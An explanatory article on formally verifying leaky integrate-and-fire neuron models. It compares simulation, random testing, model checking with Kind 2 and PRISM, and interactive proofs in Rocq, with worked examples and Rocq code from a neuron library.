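# Machine-checked proofs about neural network models in an interactive theorem prover

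## Spiking neurons and proof assistants: the background

A machine-checked proof about a neural network model is a mathematical proof that the model always behaves in a stated way, written so that a program called a proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, can check every step. A person defines the model exactly, states a property of it as a theorem, and works out the proof with the program's help. Once the program accepts the proof, the theorem holds for every case it covers. There may be infinitely many cases, such as every sequence of inputs, however long, or every connection strength between two limits.

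Researchers have written machine-checked proofs about models of biological neurons, networks whose outputs feed back as inputs, and trained networks. *Modelling and Verifying Neuronal Archetypes in Rocq* (Bahrami, Zucchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a library of definitions and proved lemmas about single biological neurons and small circuits. Each circuit has only a few cells, but biologists think circuits of this kind drive rhythmic movements such as walking.

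Such circuits are hard to study in living tissue. *On the use of formal methods to model and verify neuronal archetypes* (De Maria, Bahrami and colleagues, 2022) explains that electrodes can record several neurons at once, but experimenters can learn little from the recordings about which cells connect to which. They can show statistically that two neurons act together without knowing whether a fibre joins them. In a mathematical model the wiring is known exactly, so one can ask what follows from it.

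### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

A biological neuron receives short electrical pulses, or spikes, from other neurons. Each spike shifts the voltage across the cell's membrane, called the membrane potential. Some connections push the potential up (excitation) and others push it down (inhibition). The effect of a spike fades because the membrane leaks. If enough excitation arrives before it fades, the potential passes a threshold and the cell sends its own spike down its output fibre.

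The leaky integrate-and-fire model, which goes back to Louis Lapicque's work of 1907, keeps these features and little else. In the version that Bahrami and colleagues use, time runs in whole steps and every signal is either 0 (no spike) or 1 (spike). A neuron has m inputs. Input number i has a weight wᵢ between −1 and 1, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The neuron also has a threshold τ, which is greater than 0, and a leak factor r between 0 and 1. All of these are rational numbers, that is, exact fractions. If xᵢ(t) stands for the signal on input i at time t, the potential p starts at p(0) = 0 and then follows this rule:

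p(t) = w₁·x₁(t) + … + wₘ·xₘ(t) + r·p(t−1), if p(t−1) < τ

p(t) = w₁·x₁(t) + … + wₘ·xₘ(t), if p(t−1) ≥ τ

The output y depends only on the current potential:

y(t) = 1 if p(t) ≥ τ, and y(t) = 0 otherwise

Despite its name, the leak factor r is the fraction of the old potential that remains at the next step, so a neuron with r = 1 does not leak and one with r = 0 retains none of its old potential. The second line of the rule for p is the reset. The potential keeps its high value at the step when the neuron fires, and the next step's sum omits it.

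For example, a neuron with one input of weight 1/2, a leak factor of 1/2 and a threshold of 3/4 might receive the signals 1, 1, 1, 0, 1.

| Time | Input | Carried over from the last step | Potential | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | half of 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | nothing, because the neuron fired | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | half of 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
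| 5 | 1 | half of 1/4 = 1/8 | 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 | 0 |

One spike is too weak to make this neuron fire. Two spikes at consecutive times are enough, since the potential only has to reach the threshold, not exceed it. The spikes at times 3 and 5 don't make it fire, because too much of the first has leaked away by the time the second arrives.

Repeatedly substituting the rule for p into itself shows that a spike that arrived e steps ago counts for rᵉ times its original weight, as long as the neuron has not fired since. Once the neuron fires, everything up to that moment drops out of the sum permanently. De Maria and colleagues note that the model therefore cannot reproduce any behaviour in which a real neuron's response depends on what happened before its last spike. The Hodgkin–Huxley model describes the membrane in much more detail and reproduces more of what real neurons do, but De Maria and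 colleagues judge that it requires too much computation for formal verification. The McCulloch–Pitts neuron of 1943, at the simple extreme, has weights and a threshold but no memory, so its output depends only on the present inputs. The units in most artificial networks do not spike either. They output real numbers, which can be read as firing rates.

### What a proof assistant does

The neuron library is built on the proof assistant Rocq. According to the Rocq Prover project, Rocq began in 1984 with an implementation by Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet at the Rocquencourt site of the French research institute INRIA. It was called Coq for most of its history, so older papers about "Coq" concern the same system. The Rocq Prover (2025) developers completed the name change with version 9.0, released on 12 March 2025.

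Definitions in Rocq are small programs. For example, to define the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs, one writes a function that goes through the inputs one at a time and adds the weight of each input whose signal is 1. One can run this function on specific numbers, or prove statements about it with variables in place of the numbers. Every expression has a type, such as natural number, rational number or list of rational numbers, and Rocq rejects an expression whose types do not fit together.

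Unlike ordinary programming languages, Rocq requires a function that calls itself to do so on a smaller piece of its argument, such as the rest of a list after its first element. This guarantees that the function eventually stops. The University of Maryland's *Induction in Rocq* explains that proofs in Rocq are themselves programs, and a program that loops forever could pass for a proof of a false statement. Rocq also rejects some functions that would always stop, and programmers have to rewrite these in a form that it accepts.

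A theorem is a statement, typically one that begins with "for all". Bahrami's (2021) thesis, *Modelling and Verifying Dynamic Properties of Neuronal Networks in Coq*, introduces the subject with an easy example: for all natural numbers a, b and c, if a = b then a + c = b + c. To prove it, the user types commands called tactics, and Coq displays the known facts above a line and the goal below it. The tactic `intros` moves a, b, c and the assumption a = b above the line, leaving a + c = b + c as the goal. Next, `rewrite` uses the assumption to replace a with b, and the goal becomes b + c = b + c. Both sides are now identical, so `reflexivity` finishes the proof.

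That theorem doesn't need a machine-checked proof, but machine checking helps with long arguments that split into many cases, where a person working on paper can easily skip one. De Maria and colleagues write that formal checking of handwritten proofs has often turned up mistakes and missing cases. They also cite two large projects in which Coq users verified a compiler for a large part of the C programming language and proved the Feit–Thompson theorem, a major result in algebra that took more than six years to formalize.

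Tactics can be complex programs with bugs of their own, so Rocq separates searching for a proof from checking it. As the tactics run, they build a proof term, a complete record of the argument in Rocq's core language. In the Rocq Prover's *A Tour of Rocq*, the term for a small theorem about the length of lists takes only a few lines. When the user types `Qed`, a small component called the kernel checks that the finished term proves the stated theorem. If a faulty tactic has built a bad term, the kernel rejects it. This design, which the Rocq Prover manual calls the de Bruijn criterion, lets users install complicated tactics written by strangers and still rely only on the kernel for the soundness of the result. The kernel cannot check whether the definitions describe the right neuron.

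Isabelle, Lean, Agda and Imandra are other systems for writing machine-checked proofs, with different logics and amounts of automation. Bahrami and colleagues avoided Rocq's advanced features in the neuron library, and they think translating it to a system such as Isabelle would be fairly easy.

### Induction and invariants

If the threshold of the neuron in the table is raised from 3/4 to 1 and the neuron receives a spike at every step, its potential climbs to 1/2, then 3/4, 7/8, 15/16, and so on, always closer to 1. A simulation of a thousand steps cannot show whether the neuron will ever fire, because it leaves step 1,001 and all other input sequences untested.

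The inputs that a neuron has received so far form a finite list, so a property can be proved for all such lists by induction. The base case is that the property holds for the empty list. The inductive case is that if it holds for a list, it also holds for that list with one more element added. These cases cover lists of every length because any finite list can be built from the empty one by adding elements.

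We can prove by induction on the list of inputs that this neuron's potential stays below 1. Before any input arrives, the potential is 0, so the base case holds. For the inductive case, suppose the potential is below 1 after some list of inputs, and let one more signal arrive. The leak halves the old potential, leaving less than 1/2, and the signal adds at most 1/2, so the new potential is also below 1. The neuron therefore never fires, for any input of any length.

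In Rocq, the `induction` tactic splits the goal into these two cases and, in the second, adds the claim for the shorter list to the known facts. The library stores the newest input at the front of the list, so each added element represents one more time step.

The same kind of argument works without specific numbers. Bahrami and colleagues prove that if none of a neuron's weights is negative, its potential is never negative, whatever the number of inputs, the threshold or the leak factor r. The potential starts at 0. At each step, the weighted sum of the new signals is 0 or more because it adds up weights that are all 0 or more. If the neuron has just fired, this sum is the new potential. Otherwise, the new potential is this sum plus r times the old potential. Neither r nor the old potential is negative, so the new potential is also 0 or more.

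An invariant is a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. (The University of Washington's *Lecture 4*, on transition systems, calls this an "inductive invariant" and uses "invariant" for any property that is true of every state the system can reach.) "The potential is below 1" is an invariant of the neuron with the raised threshold, and "the potential is not negative" is an invariant of every neuron without inhibitory inputs.

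Some properties are always true but cannot be proved directly by induction. The Washington lecture gives the example of a robot on a grid that starts at (0, 5) and moves either one square up or one square diagonally down to the right. The robot never comes within distance 3 of the origin. A direct proof by induction fails because (0, −4) is at a safe distance, but one move up leads to (0, −3), which is too close. The robot can never reach (0, −4), but the claim about distance does not exclude that point.

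The remedy is to prove the stronger claim that x + y is always at least 5. The sum starts at 5, a move up adds 1, and a diagonal move leaves it unchanged. Every point with x + y at least 5 lies more than 3 from the origin, so the original claim follows. Someone has to think of using x + y before Rocq can check this argument.

### From model checking to a general library

The work on neurons began with a different technique, model checking, in which a program automatically decides whether a model has a given property. From 2016, De Maria and co-workers in France described small neuronal circuits in Lustre, a programming language for systems that react to inputs step by step. They called these circuits archetypes because they thought larger circuits were built from them, and they chose which properties to check after long discussions with neurophysiologists. They then used model checkers to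 confirm the properties for particular ranges of parameter values.

The first Coq proofs followed in December 2018, in Bahrami, De Maria and Felty's *Modelling and Verifying Dynamic Properties of Biological Neural Networks in Coq*. The paper proves four properties, most of them about single neurons, for inputs of any length. Bahrami's thesis extended the method to loops of two neurons and to a first combination of two archetypes. In 2022 De Maria and colleagues compared model checking with Coq and found that model checking took less effort, while Coq could express and prove more general statements.

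The earlier Coq work encoded each archetype separately. For the 2025 library, Bahrami and colleagues started from a general definition of a circuit and treated the archetypes as special cases, so a lemma proved about circuits applies to every archetype. The library defines seven archetypes, and the paper proves a representative property for six of them.

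## What a test run, a model checker and a proof can each establish

A guarantee about a network model applies only to the cases included in its "for all". In a spiking network, these cases can differ in the input sequence, the number of steps, the parameter values (weights, thresholds and leak factors) and the number of neurons. "This neuron never fires" might mean that one neuron stayed silent in one simulation of 50 steps, or that no neuron whose parameters satisfy a certain inequality ever fires, whatever its inputs. The table gives the widest range of cases that each method normally covers.

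| Method | Input sequences | Number of steps | Parameter values | Number of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulation | one | fixed | one set | fixed |
| Random testing | a sample, with a statistical bound on the rest | fixed | one set, or a sample | fixed |
| Model checking | all | all if the tool finds a proof, otherwise up to a limit | one set, or all within stated limits | fixed |
| Interactive proof | all | all | all that satisfy the theorem's inequalities | all |

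### A neuron that charges slowly

Take a neuron with one input, a leak factor of 9/10 and a threshold of 1, and send it a spike at every step. Each step keeps nine tenths of the old potential and adds the weight w. After n steps without firing, the potential is

p(n) = w·(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = w·(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards 0 and the potential rises towards 10w without reaching it. If w = 0.1, that limit equals the threshold, so the neuron never fires. If w is slightly more than 0.1, the limit is slightly above the threshold, so the neuron fires, but late.

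| Weight | Potential after 50 steps | First spike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.994846 | never |
| 0.1000001 | 0.994847 | step 132 |
| 0.1001 | 0.995841 | step 66 |

The firing times come from solving p(n) ≥ 1, which gives 0.9ⁿ ≤ 1 − 0.1/w. For w = 0.1001, the right-hand side is about 0.000999, and the smallest n that satisfies the inequality is 66. Making the excess of w over 0.1 ten times smaller delays the first spike by about 22 steps.

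All three neurons stay silent in a 50-step test. In a 100-step test, the neuron with weight 0.1001 fires, but the one with weight 0.1000001 still does not. In general, a neuron stays silent throughout an N-step test and fires afterwards if its weight is above 0.1 but below 0.1/(1 − 0.9ᴺ). For N = 50, the upper bound is about 0.1005. A longer test shrinks this range but never eliminates it, so no fixed test length works for every weight.

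An invariant settles the matter for all these neurons at once. Suppose that a neuron has one input, a threshold τ > 0, a leak factor r with 0 < r ≤ 1, and a weight w with

0 ≤ w ≤ (1 − r)·τ

Then it never fires, for any input sequence of any length. The invariant is "the potential is below the threshold". It holds at the start, because p(0) = 0 and τ is positive. Now suppose that it holds at time t − 1. The neuron has not just fired, so

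p(t) = w·x(t) + r·p(t−1)

The signal x(t) is 0 or 1, so the first term is at most w, which is at most (1 − r)·τ. The second term is less than r·τ, because p(t−1) < τ and r is positive. The sum is therefore less than (1 − r)·τ + r·τ = τ, so the invariant also holds at time t.

The condition r > 0 is easy to leave out. With r = 0 and w = τ, the inequality on w still holds, but a single spike brings the potential to the threshold and the neuron fires. The condition matters only for the difference between "less than" and "at most", but Rocq would not accept the proof without it.

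For 0 < r ≤ 1, the inequality also can't be loosened. If w is greater than (1 − r)·τ, a constant input eventually makes the neuron fire. When r < 1, the potential climbs towards w/(1 − r), which is above τ, and when r = 1, it grows by w at every step. With r = 0.9 and τ = 1, the boundary is the weight 0.1 in the table.

This theorem covers every input, every run length and an infinite set of parameter values, but only for a single neuron. A proof can cover networks of every size by also using induction on the number of neurons. De Maria and colleagues do this in Coq to prove that a chain of any length n, in which every neuron's weight exceeds its threshold, passes on its input unchanged after n steps.

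### What random tests give

Testing gives a statistical guarantee. Suppose each test draws an input sequence at random, runs the model for a fixed number of steps and checks the property. Let q be the probability that such a test fails. Then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about e⁻³, or 5%, when q = 3/n, and smaller when q is larger. So if n tests all pass, we can say with 95% confidence that q is at most about 3/n. For example, if 3,000 tests all pass, this bound is about 1 in 1,000.

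This bound requires no understanding of the model, and it is the same for one neuron as for a network of a billion. But it assumes that the inputs in use follow the same probability distribution as the test inputs, and it may not hold if they don't.

Suppose a fair coin decides each input signal to the neuron with weight 0.1001. The potential always stays below 1.001, so the neuron can fire only if missing spikes have lowered the potential by less than 0.001. A spike missing from 43 steps ago lowers it by 0.1001 × 0.9⁴³, or about 0.00108, which is too much. The neuron can therefore fire only after at least 44 spikes in a row. At any given step the chance of that is at most 1 in 2⁴⁴, or about 1 in 18 trillion. A million random tests of 1,000 steps each would almost certainly all pass, even though the same neuron fires at step 66 under constant stimulation. The resulting bound of 3 in a million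 would still be correct for coin-flip inputs.

A related bound covers the error rate of a trained classifier, which normally makes some errors. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, the true error rate exceeds the rate observed on n random examples by at most √(ln 20 / (2n)). For 40,000 examples, this is about 0.6 percentage points. The inequality applies to a classifier that was fixed before the examples were drawn. If the examples are the training data, the bound has to hold for every classifier that training might have produced, which makes it looser.

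*Certifying the True Error* (Bagnall and Stewart, 2019) proves bounds in Coq both from test examples and from training error. Its system, MLCert, also turns learning procedures written in Coq into runnable programs, so the procedure with the proved bound is the one that trains the classifier. On EMNIST, a collection of images of handwritten characters, the best bound from test examples guaranteed 94% accuracy and required 40,000 examples. The best bound from training error guaranteed 77%. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general bound of this type in Lean. In all this work, the proof assistant checks the derivation of the bound but not the assumption that future examples come from the same source as the old ones.

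### Archetypes in Lustre and Kind 2

A model checker analyzes all inputs at once instead of sampling them. The French group's archetype models are written in Lustre, where each variable is an infinite sequence with one value per time step. The expression `pre(X)` is the value of X one step earlier.

The user states a property by writing another Lustre program, called an observer, that reads the network's inputs and outputs and returns true at each step where the property holds. For example, an observer for "the neuron never fires twice in a row" compares the output with `pre` of the output. The model checker then tries to prove that the observer returns true at every step for every input, or to find an input sequence that makes it return false. This counterexample shows the user what to repair.

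Unlike the neuron in the Rocq library, the neuron in these programs sums only its most recent inputs. De Maria and colleagues use a five-step window, with the whole numbers 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1 representing how much of each input remains, from newest to oldest. The window gives the neuron a finite memory, which makes model checking easier but can change the answer. With a five-step window, the potential of the slow-charging neuron never exceeds w·(1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁴), or about 4.1w, so a neuron with weight 0.1001 would never fire.

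A longer window doesn't necessarily help. *Verification of Temporal Properties of Neuronal Archetypes Modeled as Synchronous Reactive Systems* (De Maria, Muzy and colleagues, 2016) sets the window's length so that an input is ignored once less than a chosen share of it, such as 1%, remains. For a leak factor of 0.9, this rule gives a window of 44 steps. The potential of the neuron with weight 0.1001 then levels off at about 0.992, so the neuron still never fires. The window's error, though below 1%, is larger than the neuron's 0.1% margin over the threshold.

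The group used several model checkers and settled on Kind 2, an open-source tool for Lustre programs. For suitable parameter values, Kind 2 confirmed properties including the following.

| Network | Property |
|---|---|
| One neuron with one input | It either repeats its input one step later or never fires twice in a row |
| Negative loop: A excites B, and B inhibits A | Under constant input, A repeats the pattern 1, 1, 0, 0 |
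| Inhibition: A inhibits B | Under constant input, B stops firing |
| Contralateral inhibition: A and B inhibit each other | Under constant input, one keeps firing and the other falls silent |
| Negative loop with a chain of n input-repeating neurons between A and B | Under constant input, A fires for n + 2 steps, rests for n + 2 steps, and so on |

The largest networks had 20 neurons. On an ordinary laptop, De Maria and colleagues measured at most 0.15 seconds for a single neuron, 0.25 seconds for an archetype and 0.36 seconds for two joined archetypes. Networks with a circuit that generated repeating input patterns took up to 53.55 seconds.

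In their 2016 comparison, de Maria and colleagues tried five model checkers on seven properties. Kind 2 proved all seven. Luke and Rantanplan each proved six and ran for a very long time on the other. Nbac proved three and stopped early on four, and Lesar, which has difficulty with integer arithmetic, proved none. In each failure the tool reached no conclusion, so the failures do not show that the properties are false.

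Some properties turned out to be false for particular parameters. In one chain of four neurons, for instance, the last neuron never fired even under constant input. The group also mapped the pairs of inhibitory weights for which contralateral inhibition produces a winner. The 2016 map marks a pair as a success if one neuron has won within 4 steps and as a failure if neither has won within 10. Like a 50-step simulation, the map doesn't show what happens after its last step, so a pair marked as a failure might still produce a winner at step 11.

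De Maria, L'Yvonnet and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling and Formal Verification of Neuronal Archetypes Coupling*, tested the inhibition circuit with every repeating input pattern shorter than eight steps. With the original weights, only constant input silenced the inhibited neuron, but with stronger inhibition other patterns silenced it too. The strength required depended on the order of the spikes as well as their number, so the pattern 0110100 and its reverse needed different strengths of inhibition.

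### Inputs of any length

Some model checkers can handle inputs of arbitrary length, including Kind 2, the one Bahrami and colleagues name. They are wrong to write that model checkers "do not handle inputs of arbitrary length", which they give as one reason for choosing Rocq. The Kind 2 documentation describes the tool's output as a list of the properties that are true for all inputs, and an input to a Lustre program has no end. The 2016 paper also reports testing most of its properties for all possible inputs.

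The claim may come from a passage in the 2022 comparison, where De Maria and colleagues write that Kind 2 could check a simple series only for "a fixed length", while Coq could prove the property for every length. Length here seems to mean the number of neurons in the series, not the number of signals it receives.

Kind 2 can cover unlimited time because it also uses induction, in a form called k-induction. For some whole number k, it tries to establish two facts:

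- The property holds during the first k steps, for every input.
- Whenever the property holds at k steps in a row, it also holds at the next step.

Kind 2 passes both questions to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical constraints, so a person doesn't have to write the proof. For the neuron with weight 0.1 and k = 1, the second question is whether 0.9·p + 0.1·x can be at least 1 when p < 1 and the signal x is 0 or 1. It can't, so the neuron stays silent forever on every input.

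The weight w can also be an unknown constant between 0 and 0.1. The constraints are still linear, and SMT solvers handle linear constraints reliably, so Kind 2 can cover infinitely many parameter values. De Maria and colleagues observed this in 2016, when Luke and Rantanplan found individual pairs of weights for which contralateral inhibition settles and Kind 2 found an infinite set of such pairs.

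One real limit of model checking is that each check covers a fixed number of neurons. Lustre has arrays, but its compiler expands each one into separate variables, so the programmer must fix the array's size in advance (de Maria, Muzy and colleagues, 2016, *Verification of Temporal Properties of Neuronal Archetypes Using Synchronous Models*). Chains of three and four neurons are therefore separate programs, and each needs its own check. No number of these checks covers chains of every length, but a proof in Rocq can, by induction on the list of neurons.

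Constraints are also harder to solve when they multiply unknowns. If the leak factor r is unknown as well as the potential p, the constraints contain the product r·p and are no longer linear. An SMT solver may still find an answer for a small problem like the silent neuron, but it can take far longer or return "unknown". De Maria and colleagues write that, in practice, their observers could not cover the whole parameter space.

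Even with fixed parameters, k-induction can fail to prove a true property. For example, a neuron with weight 1, threshold 1 and leak factor 1/2 fires whenever a spike arrives, because its potential is never negative and each spike adds 1. But the inductive step covers any k consecutive time steps at which this property holds, including those that start from a potential the neuron can never have.

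For example, the solver may start from a very negative potential and let k steps pass without an input spike. The property holds at each of these steps because no spike arrives. If the potential is still well below zero when a spike does arrive, the neuron doesn't fire and the inductive step fails. Increasing k doesn't help, because the solver can always start from a lower potential.

As with the robot on the grid, the remedy is to prove a stronger claim, here one that includes "the potential is never negative". Kind 2 searches for such extra facts automatically, partly by testing statements built from templates. If it finds none that helps, it may not reach a verdict, and a person has to supply the missing fact. The five-step window avoids this problem because any impossible value in the neuron's memory disappears after a few steps.

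According to its development team's package description, Kind 2 checks only safety properties, which are properties that a finite run can violate. This excludes statements that something will eventually happen. For example, "the neuron never fires" is a safety property because one spike refutes it. No finite run can refute "the neuron eventually fires", since the neuron may still spike after the run ends.

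A user can add a deadline and ask Kind 2 to prove that every neuron with a weight of at least 0.1001 fires within 66 steps of constant input. But the delay before firing grows without limit as the weight approaches 0.1, so no single deadline works for all weights above 0.1. In Rocq, the theorem can state that the neuron eventually fires for every weight above 0.1.

Model checking still has a clear advantage when a property is false, because Kind 2 can produce an input sequence that breaks it. A user stuck on a proof in Rocq has to work out whether the theorem is wrong or the proof needs a better idea. De Maria and colleagues therefore recommend first checking a property with a model checker for some important parameter values, using any counterexamples to repair the model, and only then attempting the general proof.

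### Neurons that fire at random

Real neurons, unlike those discussed so far, do not always respond in the same way to the same inputs. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification*, Yao, De Maria and De Simone (2025) give each neuron a probability of firing that rises with its potential. After a spike, the neuron cannot fire during a first refractory period, and fires only with reduced probability during a second.

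A network of such neurons forms a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. The model checker PRISM computes the probability that a Markov chain has a given property. For example, to find the chance of ever reaching a target state, it can treat the chance from each state as an unknown. Each unknown is the weighted average of the unknowns for the possible next states. The resulting system of equations covers runs of any length.

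For two neurons that inhibit each other under constant input, Yao and colleagues used the model checker PRISM to compute the probability that one neuron eventually stops firing forever while the other continues. PRISM returned 1.0 in 372 milliseconds. This result covers unlimited time, but only one set of parameters and one input. To keep the number of states finite, they also round the potential down to a whole number and confine it to a fixed range. They use PRISM for medium-sized networks and simulation for large ones.

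The main obstacle to model checking is the number of states, which can multiply with each added neuron. In *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc (2026) compared how many states small networks can reach in a detailed model, which includes refractory periods, and in a simplified one that rounds the weights to whole numbers from −3 to 3.

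| Network | Detailed model | Rounded weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 neuron | 18 | 6 |
| Chain of 2 | 246 | 11 |
| Chain of 3 | 13,180 | 28 |
| Chain of 4 | 362,289 | 88 |
| Diamond of 5 | out of memory | 98 |

By one estimate, PRISM can handle detailed chains of about four neurons with 2 gigabytes of memory, or eight with rounded weights. Kind 2 handled 20 neurons, partly because those neurons were simpler and partly because it uses an SMT solver, which works with constraints and doesn't have to list the states one by one.

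Rounding the weights reduces the number of states less than Zandian Jazi and colleagues' theory suggests. They start from the largest conceivable number of states and calculate a reduction by a factor of about 17 per neuron, or 89,500 for a chain of four. But a network reaches only some of these states. In their own measurements without refractory periods, a chain of four has 6,917 reachable states, so rounding reduces the number by a factor of about 79.

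Rounding also changes the neuron's behaviour. In the original model, weights run from −100 to 100. Zandian Jazi and colleagues point out that a neuron whose weight and threshold are both 80 fires on a single spike. After rounding, the weight is 2 and the threshold is 3, so one spike is no longer enough. They prove that the original and rounded neurons behave differently only when the sum of the inputs is close to the threshold.

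That theorem covers the inputs of a single step, but larger disagreements can build up over several steps. Take a neuron with a leak factor of 0.9, a weight of 33 and a threshold of 100. Under constant input and without randomness, its potential rises from 33 to 62.7, 89.4 and 113.5, and it fires at the fourth step. After rounding, the weight is 1 and the threshold is 3. The simplified model also rounds the leaked potential down to a whole number at every step, so 0.9 × 1 becomes 0. Each new input then adds 1, so the potential stays at 1. A model checker could correctly prove that this simplified neuron never fires, although the original fires every four steps.

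## Defining one neuron and proving how it behaves for every input

Bahrami and colleagues express the equations of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron in Rocq as two records and a few short functions. A record is a group of named fields, each with its own type. One record, `NeuronFeature`, contains everything about a neuron that stays fixed, and the other, `Neuron`, represents the neuron at a particular moment.

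### The fixed features

`NeuronFeature` has eight fields. Four hold data and four hold proofs about the data.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `Id : nat` | A natural number that identifies the neuron |
| `Weights : nat -> Q` | A function that gives a rational weight for each source of input |
| `Leak_Factor : Q` | The leak factor r |
| `Tau : Q` | The threshold τ |
| `LeakRange : 0 <= Leak_Factor <= 1` | A proof that r is between 0 and 1 |
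| `PosTau : 0 < Tau` | A proof that the threshold is positive |
| `WRange : forall x, -1 <= Weights x <= 1` | A proof that every weight is between −1 and 1 |
| `WId : Weights Id = 0` | A proof that the neuron has no connection to itself |

Neurons and outside sources of input share one numbering, and a weight of 0 means no connection. Because `Weights` gives a value for every natural number, the library's functions also take a number `len`, the size of the neuron's surroundings, and use only the weights of sources 0 to `len` − 1. Some real neurons connect to themselves, but Bahrami and colleagues leave out these connections because their function is not fully understood.

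In Rocq, a proof is a value whose type is the statement it proves. To build a `NeuronFeature`, a user therefore has to supply the four proofs along with the four pieces of data. Proving 0 < 3/4 for a threshold of 3/4 is a routine calculation. A neuron with threshold 0 cannot be built, because the user would need a proof of 0 < 0, which does not exist. A theorem about every neuron can use the four proved facts without listing them as hypotheses.

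The conditions can still be wrong. An earlier version of the weight condition, printed in Bahrami's thesis, should compare every weight in a list with −1 and 1. It compares only the first, so a neuron with weights 1/2 and 5 would pass. This error doesn't affect the theorems below, because their proofs don't use the limits on the weights. The newer `WRange` avoids the problem by stating the condition for all x.

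### The changing state

The `Neuron` record contains the fixed features and adds the neuron's state.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `Output : list bool` | All outputs so far, newest first |
| `CurPot : Q` | The current potential |
| `Feature : NeuronFeature` | The fixed features |
| `CurPot_Output : (Tau Feature <=? CurPot) = hd false Output` | A proof that the newest output agrees with the potential |

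In the last field, `<=?` compares two numbers and returns `true` or `false`, and `hd` takes the first element of the list (or `false` if the list is empty). The field rules out a neuron whose potential has reached the threshold but whose newest output is "no spike". From here on, 1 stands for `true` and 0 for `false`.

The function `SetNeuron` turns a set of features into a neuron at time 0, with potential 0 and the output list [0]. Bahrami and colleagues call such a neuron "initial". All the theorems below concern an initial neuron that then receives a list of inputs.

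### One step and many steps

The function `potential` computes the weighted sum of the signals that arrive at one step. In slightly simplified form, it is:

```
Fixpoint potential (ws : nat -> Q) (inp : nat -> bool) (len : nat) : Q :=
  match len with
  | O   => 0
  | S n => if inp n then potential ws inp n + ws n
           else potential ws inp n
  end.
```

The first line names the function's three arguments (the weights, the signals and the number of sources) and states that the result is a rational number. `Fixpoint` marks the function as one that calls itself. The `match` separates two cases. If there are no sources (`O` is the natural number zero), the sum is 0. If there are n + 1 sources (`S n` is the number after n), the function computes the sum for sources 0 to n − 1. It then adds the weight of source n if that source has sent a spike.

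The next function turns the sum into a new potential:

```
Definition NextPotential (N : Neuron) (inp : nat -> bool) (len : nat) : Q :=
  let s := potential (Weights (Feature N)) inp len in
  if Tau (Feature N) <=? CurPot N
  then s
  else s + Leak_Factor (Feature N) * CurPot N.
```

Here `CurPot N` is still the old potential, written p(t−1) in the equations, and the two branches match the two lines of the rule for p.

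`NextNeuron` then builds the neuron at the next moment:

```
Definition NextNeuron (inp : nat -> bool) (len : nat) (N : Neuron) : Neuron :=
  let p := NextPotential N inp len in
  MakeNeuron (NextOutput N p :: Output N) p (Feature N) eq_refl.
```

`NextOutput` compares p with the threshold, and `::` adds the result to the front of the output list. The new potential is p, and the features stay the same. The final argument must be a proof that the newest output agrees with the potential. Because `NextOutput` is defined as that comparison, both sides of the equation compute to the same value. The proof is therefore just `eq_refl`, Rocq's proof that anything equals itself.

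A last function handles a whole list of inputs:

```
Fixpoint AfterNstepsNeuron (N : Neuron) (inps : list (nat -> bool))
                           (len : nat) : Neuron :=
  match inps with
  | []     => N
  | h :: t => NextNeuron h len (AfterNstepsNeuron N t len)
  end.
```

If the input list is empty, the function returns the neuron unchanged. Otherwise, the list consists of the newest input h and a list t of older inputs. The function processes t first and then takes one more step with h.

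The neuron from the first worked example (weight 1/2, leak factor 1/2, threshold 3/4) goes through these states when it receives three spikes in a row:

| Signals so far, newest first | `CurPot` | `Output` |
|---|---|---|
| [] | 0 | [0] |
| [1] | 1/2 | [0; 0] |
| [1; 1] | 3/4 | [1; 0; 0] |
| [1; 1; 1] | 1/2 | [0; 1; 0; 0] |

The functions also work with variables in place of numbers. Bahrami and colleagues follow a neuron with an unknown weight w through a spike and then a silent step. After the spike, the potential is w, and the calculation splits into two cases depending on whether w reaches τ. Proofs about neurons consist largely of such splits. If w ≥ τ, the neuron fires and resets, ending with potential 0 and output [0; 1; 0]. If w < τ, it ends with potential r·w and output [0; 0; 0].

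### The signs of the weights

Two theorems hold for any number of inputs. In both, N is an initial neuron, and the conclusion holds after every list of inputs.

- **Non-negative potential:** if w(id) ≥ 0 for every source id < `len`, then the potential of N is at least 0.
- **Inhibitor effect:** if w(id) ≤ 0 for every source id < `len`, then every output of N is 0.

The first property is the invariant from the introduction to induction. Its proof in Rocq needs a second induction, on the number of sources, to show that the weighted sum is never negative. With no sources the sum is 0, and each further source adds either nothing or a nonnegative weight.

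If one weight is negative, the theorem can fail. For example, with weights of 1/2 and −1/4, a leak factor of 1/2 and a threshold of 1, the potential drops to −1/4 if only the second source sends a spike at the first step. A simulation in which both sources fire at every step would produce only positive potentials (1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, rising towards 1/2).

The proof also uses `LeakRange`, which is not listed among the hypotheses because it is part of the record. If r could be −1/2, a neuron with one input of weight 1/2 and a threshold of 1 would have potential 1/2 after one input spike and −1/4 after a further step with no spike. A simulation with a spike at every step would also not show the negative potential, because the potential would go from 1/2 to 1/4 and settle near 1/3.

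The same argument with the signs reversed proves the inhibitor effect. The potential starts at 0, the weighted sum is never positive, and multiplying a zero or negative potential by r never makes it positive. So the potential never rises above 0, which is below the threshold. Bahrami and colleagues instead prove that the potential stays below the threshold, which also requires r to be at most 1.

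In 2018, Bahrami and colleagues proved the inhibitor effect only for a neuron with a single input and left the case of several inputs for later. They hoped the general result would help identify inactive zones of the brain, where disease has disabled a neuron's excitatory inputs and left the inhibitory ones. It could also simplify a network, because a neuron that never fires has no effect on the others and can be removed.

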